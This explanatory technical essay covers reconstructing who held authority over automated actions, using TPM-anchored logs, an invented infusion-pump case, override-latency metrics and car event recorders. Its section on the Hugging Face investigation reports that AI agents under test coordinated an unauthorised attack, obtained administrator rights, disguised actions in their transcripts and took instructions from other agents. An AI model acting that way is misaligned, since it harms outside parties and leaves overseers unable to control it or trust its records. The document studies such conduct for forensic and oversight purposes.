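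Post-quantum TPMs are beginning to appear. wolfSSL's *SEALSQ Announces wolfTPM Support for Its Post-Quantum TPM Technology* reports successful ML-DSA tests on a physical TPM, SEALSQ's QVault, though this is a supplier's own account. According to Quantum Computing Report, the QVault leaves the factory with RSA and elliptic-curve endorsement certificates. An ML-DSA quote from it would resist a quantum attack, but the proof that the signing key belonged to a genuine chip might still depend on RSA or elliptic-curve algorithms. Infineon's *Future-proof security solution* (2022) describes a narrower measure, a post-quantum check on the TPM's firmware updates. This would help the owner update the chip safely after the standard algorithms failed, but it does not make the chip's quotes quantum-resistant.

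A hospital that buys a conventional TPM can protect the quotes it makes now by renewing their time-stamps early enough, but it will need a post-quantum TPM for quotes made after the older algorithms fail.

### Other security hardware

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device that stores keys and signs data for other computers. HSMs typically sign far faster than a TPM, and many erase their keys if someone opens the case. But an HSM normally does not measure the server's software or isolate the logger. Anyone authorized to use the key can have the HSM sign an edited log.

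Confidential-computing processors protect the logger itself. In *Cloud-based Secure Logger For Medical Devices*, Nguyen, Acharya and colleagues designed such a logger for equipment much like the pump. A small module attached to each device numbers its messages and sends them to the logger, which runs in an Intel SGX enclave, the kind of protected memory that Custos uses. The logger signs each new digest and keeps the latest in a TPM. If a number is missing, the logger asks the module to resend the message and raises an alarm if no reply comes. This would catch a server that dropped record 2 on its way to the enclave. The design was still untested, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the module, the enclave or the TPM.

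| Device | Throughput | Isolates the logger | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | About 50 to 150 extends a second at the speeds given earlier | No | The TPM's maker, the administrator and whoever has the machine |
| HSM | Typically far more signatures than a TPM | Normally no | The HSM's maker and whoever may use or manage its keys |
| Confidential-computing processor | Over a million events a second in the Custos tests | Yes, from the operating system and its administrator | The processor's maker, the author of the logger and whoever has the machine |

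Physical possession matters for these processors as well. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) used an attack on AMD's secure coprocessor against the company's protection for virtual machines, and *faulTPM* later built on that attack. In May, AMD (2026) also disclosed a software flaw that might let an attacker with administrator rights run code in the secure coprocessor of some server processors, and it released firmware fixes. A confidential-computing processor is a good choice if the main worry is an administrator who alters the logger while it runs. If the worry is the hospital as a whole, a log that relies on such a processor needs outside anchors just as much as one that relies on a TPM.

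## Reconstructing who or what held authority

Even if the pump log has passed every check, the chip is sound, and the pump's own list of commands agrees with the log, the expert still has to work out who was in charge when the drug began to flow faster. The expert can't tell this from any single record, because a permission may depend on a duty roster, an earlier delegation, or a stop that somebody pressed a moment before.

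### The procedure

1. Verify the log and the machine that wrote it, and compare the log with other records.
2. List the matters that somebody could decide. For the pump, these are the infusion rate and whether the controller may act at all.
3. Build a timeline for each matter. Start with the policies and the roster in force, then apply every override, delegation, handover, expiry and stop in order.
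4. List the physical effects, using the evidence closest to the equipment, such as a flow sensor in the pump.
5. Match each effect to the authority in force when the effect began.
6. Put each effect in one of five classes.

| Class | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Automated under policy | A rule in force allowed the effect, and no person decided |
| Approved by a person | The rules left the decision to a person, who accepted the proposal |
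| Overridden by a person | A person replaced a decision that a rule, a system or somebody else had made |
| Contested | Credible evidence supports two incompatible answers |
| Unknown | The evidence does not support any answer |

These classes describe how an effect came about, and the expert notes separately whether the authority covered it. If the pump had risen to 8 millilitres an hour on a permit for 6, the increase would still trace back to the physician's override, but she would not have authorised that rate.

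### The pump records

The block was at 02:14:07 and the override at 02:15:42. To complete the invented case, say that the pump raised its rate at 02:15:43 and the supervisor stopped the system at 02:15:58. The log then gives this timeline for the rate of pump 12:

| Time | Who could decide the rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Until 02:15:42 | The controller for increases of up to 25 per cent, the attending physician for larger ones | Dose limits and override policy |
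| 02:15:42 to 02:15:43 | As before, but the controller could also make one increase to 6 ml/h | Record 3 |
| 02:15:43 to 02:15:58 | As before the override, because the controller had used the permit | Records 3 and 4 |
| From 02:15:58 | The supervisor; the controller could change nothing | Record 5 and the hospital's stop policy |

On this evidence, people overrode the system twice. The physician replaced the rule's block, and the supervisor ended the controller's authority to run the pump.

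The physician disputes only the first of these results. She accepts that she confirmed the override, but says the pump was already running faster when the prompt appeared. Her claim is about the physical effect, so it depends on step 4. If the flow sensor shows the rate rising at 02:15:43, the classification stands. If it shows the rate rising at 02:15:20, the increase began 22 seconds before anyone allowed it, so the expert would class it as unknown until another record showed what had caused it. If the pump kept no flow data, the increase would be contested, because the hospital's log would conflict with the physician's testimony. The TPM could not resolve that conflict, because the logger may have sent it the records in a false order.

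### Four questions behind one entry

An entry such as "rate raised to 6 ml/h, approved by P-0417" seems to say who was responsible for the increase. It runs together four questions: who proposed the increase, who was entitled to decide, who in fact decided, and what caused the pump to speed up. The logger could have written the same five records in each of these situations:

| Situation | Proposed | Entitled to decide | In fact decided | Cause of the increase |
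|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log is right | Controller | Attending physician | Attending physician | The server's command after the override |
| A nurse used the physician's open session | Controller | Attending physician | Nurse | The server's command after the override |
| The controller had already bypassed the block | Controller | Attending physician | Controller | An earlier command from the controller |
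| Somebody had already pressed the pump's buttons | Controller | Attending physician | The person at the pump | The pump's buttons |

The answers can also differ when everything works as intended. Shahid and colleagues describe a refund in which an AI agent drafts a reply to a customer and proposes a credit. A reviewer changes the amount, which takes it over a second limit, so another reviewer has to take part in the decision. After they approve it, a different agent issues the credit. A log that recorded only "credit issued" and the last agent's name would identify what caused the payment, but that agent neither proposed nor decided the amount.

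An expert should therefore answer the four questions separately and give the evidence for each. For the pump, the controller's proposal is in record 1 and the physician's entitlement is in the roster. Identifying who confirmed the override requires evidence about the terminal, and determining what caused the increase requires the pump's own records.

### When a stop and an increase arrive together

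In an otherwise identical case, the supervisor presses a stop button on a wall panel at almost the same moment that the server sends the command for the permitted increase. The panel signals the pump directly and also notifies the server.

The server logged sending the command at 02:15:43.10 and receiving notice of the stop at 02:15:43.25. The panel logged the supervisor's button press at 02:15:43.05. Each clock may be wrong by up to 0.2 seconds, so the supervisor may have pressed the button before or after the command left. The server's chain lists the command before the stop, but this shows only the order in which the server handled them.

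For the patient, what matters is the order in which the two signals reached the pump and what the pump did with them.

| Pump's own log | Result for the patient | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Increase, then stop | A fraction of a second at 6 ml/h, then no flow | Physician overrode the block; supervisor overrode the controller |
| Stop, then increase refused | No flow | Supervisor overrode the controller; there is no increase to classify |
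| Stop, then increase carried out | The pump restarts at 6 ml/h | Contested, unless the policy says which order prevails |
| No usable log | Uncertain | Unknown |

The third row is the dangerous one because the physician's permit ran until 02:25:42, so a pump that checked only the expiry time would have accepted the permit. If under hospital policy a stop cancels all earlier permits, the increase was unauthorised, and the expert can then ask why the pump accepted the command. If the policy does not cover this, two people with valid authority gave incompatible orders, and the expert cannot determine from any log whose order should have prevailed.

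Designers can prevent this situation without better clocks. The pump keeps a counter and raises it by one at every stop. The server puts the latest number it has received into each permit, and the pump rejects any permit with an older number. Suppose the number was 7 when the physician confirmed the override. After the stop it is 8, so the pump rejects a command that carries 7, however late the command arrives. To restart the pump, someone with authority must issue a new permit, which also creates the missing record of who ended the stop.

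### Order and clock time

The order in which one chip received its digests does not show when each one arrived, or whether they came before or after records on another machine.

The TPM's clock counts milliseconds while the chip has power and does not track the time of day. It saves its value at intervals so it can continue after a restart. After a sudden power cut it may resume from a slightly older value, and a flag in the signed statement indicates this possibility. The TPM's owner can move the clock forward but not back. Every quote includes the clock's reading, but extending a register does not record the time. For an important record, the logger can have the chip sign its clock reading together with the record's digest.

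A trusted time-stamping service can link this clock to the time of day:

1. The chip signs a statement that its clock reads 500,000 milliseconds.
2. The logger sends a digest of the statement to the service, which returns a receipt for 02:10:00.
3. The logger asks the chip to sign another reading, together with a digest of the receipt. The clock now reads 500,400.

At 02:10:00 the chip's clock must have read between 500,000 and 500,400. If the chip signs the digest of record 3 when its clock reads 842,300, it signs between 341.9 and 342.3 seconds after 02:10:00, or between 02:15:41.9 and 02:15:42.3. Record 3 existed by then, but the logger could have written it earlier.

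The calculation assumes that the service's clock is right and that the chip's clock runs at the right speed. If the chip's clock ran 1 per cent fast, the result would be wrong by about 3.4 seconds. The logger can repeat the exchange at 02:20 to measure the error and to check whether the hospital moved the chip's clock forward between the two exchanges.

Cross-references between logs can establish order across machines without clocks. The server puts the digest of record 3 into its command, and the pump copies that digest into its own log entry for the new rate. Nobody could have known the digest before record 3 existed, so the pump must have written its entry afterwards. The pump's reply contains a digest of that entry, which the logger copies into record 4, so record 4 must have been written after the pump's entry.

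This would answer the physician only in part, because it shows when the pump wrote its entry, and the motor could have sped up before that. If no path of references connects two entries, only clocks can indicate their order. In the variant, no path connects the button press and the server's command, and their clock readings differ by less than the possible error.

### Who was behind the signature

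Record 3 may carry a valid signature from the physician's key, but the expert still has to find out who or what used the key.

On a ward, several people may share a terminal, so a nurse may be working in a physician's open session. A key in the terminal's TPM identifies the machine, not who is using it. Badge readers, door records and the duty roster may show who was in the room. Asking for identification again at each override is better, because an open session is then not enough to authorize one.

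Delegated credentials cause a similar problem. If the physician lets an AI assistant use her account to prepare orders, the log may attribute every order to her, so the record should name the program as well as the account's owner. Shahid and colleagues also allow a group, or a stand-in for another computer system, to take part in shared work. An approval by "night team" does not identify a person, and when an approval arrives from another system, whoever or whatever issued it may be identified in that system's log.

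A personal hardware key, which is a small device or card, gives stronger evidence because it signs only after its holder enters a code or touches it. An intruder on the server can't use it without that action, and a colleague would have to borrow the device and know the code. But most of these keys have no screen, so an altered terminal could show the physician a rate of 5 millilitres an hour while sending the key a request for 6. A device that displayed the pump number and the rate before signing would let the physician notice the mismatch.

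Even if the right physician used her own key and saw the right rate, she may not have understood what she was approving. The prompt may have read only "Override limit?", without explaining that the increase was 50 per cent, and it may have been her fortieth prompt that night. An archived copy of the screen shows what information she had, and the response time suggests how long she considered it, but neither shows what she understood. The expert can usually say only that she confirmed the action and whether the screen gave enough information for an informed decision.

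### Could a person have intervened in time?

The timeline may show that a supervisor was entitled to stop an action even though nobody could have reached her before it took effect. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) treats the chance of intervening as measurable. It covers AI systems that defend computer networks, for example by disconnecting a machine that seems to be infected. The name comes from the operational design domain of a self-driving car, the set of conditions in which the car may drive itself.

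Their central measure is the probability that a qualified person can override the system within a set time:

`P_int(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ_O | s, t]`

Here *s* is the system's control state (advisory, automated but reversible, automated with high impact, or halted), *t* is the moment in question, and τ_O is the time allowed. Kang and colleagues would estimate the probability from records of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override channel was working, and who was on call.

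Kang and colleagues also use override latency, the time a person takes to override. Their default test passes if at least 95 per cent of overrides take no longer than τ_O. High-impact actions also need two approvals. The framework includes an Override Viability Score, but they do not give a formula for it.

Suppose the hospital allows 30 seconds for an override and runs 100 drills at night. A qualified person overrides the system in time in 88 of them, so the estimated probability of a timely override is 0.88, and the system fails the test. Drills in which nobody responded must count as failures, because calculating latency only from the drills that got a response would inflate the hospital's score.

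The right time limit depends on how quickly harm builds up. In the pump case, the patient received an extra 2 millilitres an hour for 15 seconds before the supervisor intervened, or about 0.008 millilitres in total. For a slow infusion, intervening within 30 seconds may be soon enough. For a single large dose that the pump delivers in two seconds, a person would have to intervene before it began.

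Kang and colleagues apply their framework to two invented cases. In one, a defence system misclassifies an approved data transfer as an attack and cuts off an important server. Staff could have overridden it in time, and the change was reversible, but the action was outside the system's permitted domain because nobody had told it about the transfer. In the other, the system locks out an organisation's users after a clock fault and alerts staff only afterwards, so it fails the test for human intervention. Because the cases are invented, they illustrate how an expert could apply the framework but are not evidence of how well it works. Each operator can change the framework's default thresholds.

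An average from drills also doesn't show what happened on one night, so the expert would still have to check whether the supervisor was on the ward, the alarm sounded, and the stop button worked. Kang and colleagues also set a suitable standard for the screen, under which a dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can understand the action and override it in time.

### What cars must record

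Vehicle regulators already require a record of who was in control. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems. These systems steer a car and control its speed, at up to 130 kilometres an hour, without further input from the driver. The regulation first entered into force on 22 January 2021. It requires every car with such a system to have a data storage system that can be used to determine how the driver and the lane-keeping system interacted.

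The recorder must store each activation of the system and each deactivation, with the reason, such as the driver using the off switch, overriding the steering, or using the brake or accelerator while holding the wheel. It must also store each transition demand, in which the system prompts the driver to take over. Reasons for a demand include a planned motorway exit, an unexpected obstacle such as roadworks, a system failure, and a driver who is unavailable or has left the seat. The recorder also stores emergency manoeuvres, collisions, serious faults, and any time the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input.

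The regulation defines an override as driver input that takes priority over the system while the system is still active, so an override does not always transfer control at once. Pressing the brake can lead to a transition demand, during which the system is still driving. If the driver does not respond, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as stopping the car. An authority timeline for the car needs a separate period for the demand, because the driver has been asked to take over but has not yet done so.

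Each entry contains the event, its reason, the date and the time to the second, accurate to within one second. The software version in use must also be identifiable. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 36 metres in one second, so the time alone may not show whether the driver took over before or after a collision. To address this, the regulation requires entries with the same time to indicate their order. The order of events in two different cars may still be unclear, because each clock may be up to a second fast or slow.

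The recorder keeps only some events. For example, it has to store the start of a lane change only if certain events follow soon after, such as an override within 5 seconds or a collision within 30 seconds. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A note to the regulation equates 2,500 time-stamped entries with about six months of use. The data must survive a crash of a specified severity and remain readable if the car loses its main power supply.

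The regulation requires "adequate protection against manipulation" and gives anti-tampering design as an example, but it doesn't prescribe a hash chain, signatures or a TPM. It also doesn't require the recorder to identify the person in the driver's seat. The data can show that a driver overrode the steering, but if two people were in the car, investigators need other evidence to establish which of them was driving.

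The record is so limited because its main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, according to a report of the UN working party on automated vehicles excerpted by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules. The working party agreed that others could use the data to decide liability, but that this was not the primary goal. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) also reports that a proposed amendment would exempt cars whose lane-keeping system has approval under a newer UN regulation on automated driving, and that the drafting group has moved its guidance on data storage into that regulation.

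### Evidence in the Hugging Face investigation

The car's recorder deals with one system and one driver. Investigators faced a much larger version of the problem after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI working for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

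OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of a message board on which the agents had exchanged, without permission, more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate these. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

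At first the investigators didn't know whether a name on the message board always referred to the same agent, and they mistook part of one agent's name for a phase of a project. A fuller set of transcripts let them trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. They found that the names were usually consistent, and could then establish which agents had done what. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

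They could also identify coordinators. One agent sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. But other agents were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. A separate timeline for each matter shows this difference, which labelling one agent "the leader" would have hidden.

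None of these assignments came from anyone with the authority to give them. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. The agents had developed their own customs for holding and vetoing actions, but did not always follow them. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. A log could accurately record that no agent vetoed the plan, but because they had so little time to respond, that record would not be evidence that they consented.

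On 13 July one agent posted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages, and by the end of that day at least 19 had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that the same key had signed several messages, but only an agent's own initial claim linked it to its key. The agents had no equivalent of the certificate a manufacturer issues to vouch for a TPM. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

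Several points remained uncertain:

- At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained actions that the agents had disguised so that the transcript showed something else. Those that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By its own account, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board by 19 July, so they could have edited it. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely.
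- Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators believed that some outside process had ended them, but did not know what it was.
- AI agents did much of the reading, because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and others may remain.

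OpenAI published its own report, which Wijk and colleagues did not see in advance and did not set out to confirm. A TPM chain with outside anchors could have ruled out later edits to the board and established the order of its messages. It would not have exposed the disguised actions, because the transcript already contained the false version when the system recorded it. An investigator following the procedure above would have to class the sudden stop on 12 July as unknown.

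### Authority and responsibility

The authority timeline is based on rules that the hospital wrote, whereas a court applies the law, which may impose duties on people and companies that don't appear in the log. The physician may have been careless even if entitled to override the limit, and a nurse who stopped a pump without authority may have saved the patient's life.

Kang and colleagues separate authority from duty. For each party, they list its role, what it may do, what it must do, and the evidence for both. The organisation that runs the system may suspend it and must rehearse overrides. The supplier may withdraw a faulty procedure and must disclose known limits. In the pump case, the manufacturer made no decision at 02:15, but a court might ask whether it should have tested the override screen with tired staff, and whether the hospital had left one physician to answer too many prompts.

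Some of this can go into a formula. Kang and colleagues suggest the following measure of how far the organisation that runs the system should be accountable for an action:

`L = α × [action outside the permitted domain] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × [required safeguards violated]`

Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The weights α, β and γ are policy choices, and they can change which of two actions scores worse. For example, staff might have had only an even chance of stopping an action inside the permitted domain, but could certainly have stopped another outside it, with no safeguards violated in either case. If α and β are both 1, the scores are 0.5 and 1, so the action outside the domain is worse. If β is raised to 3, the scores are 1.5 and 1, so the action inside the domain is worse. Kang and colleagues say that the formula is "not a damages function", and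 that meeting their list of safeguards does not give anyone legal immunity.

Moral responsibility also depends on facts such as what the physician knew, how much time she had, and whether she could realistically have refused. If the hospital gave her a vague prompt while her patient was in pain, many people would put much of the blame on the hospital, even though the log correctly shows that she made the decision.
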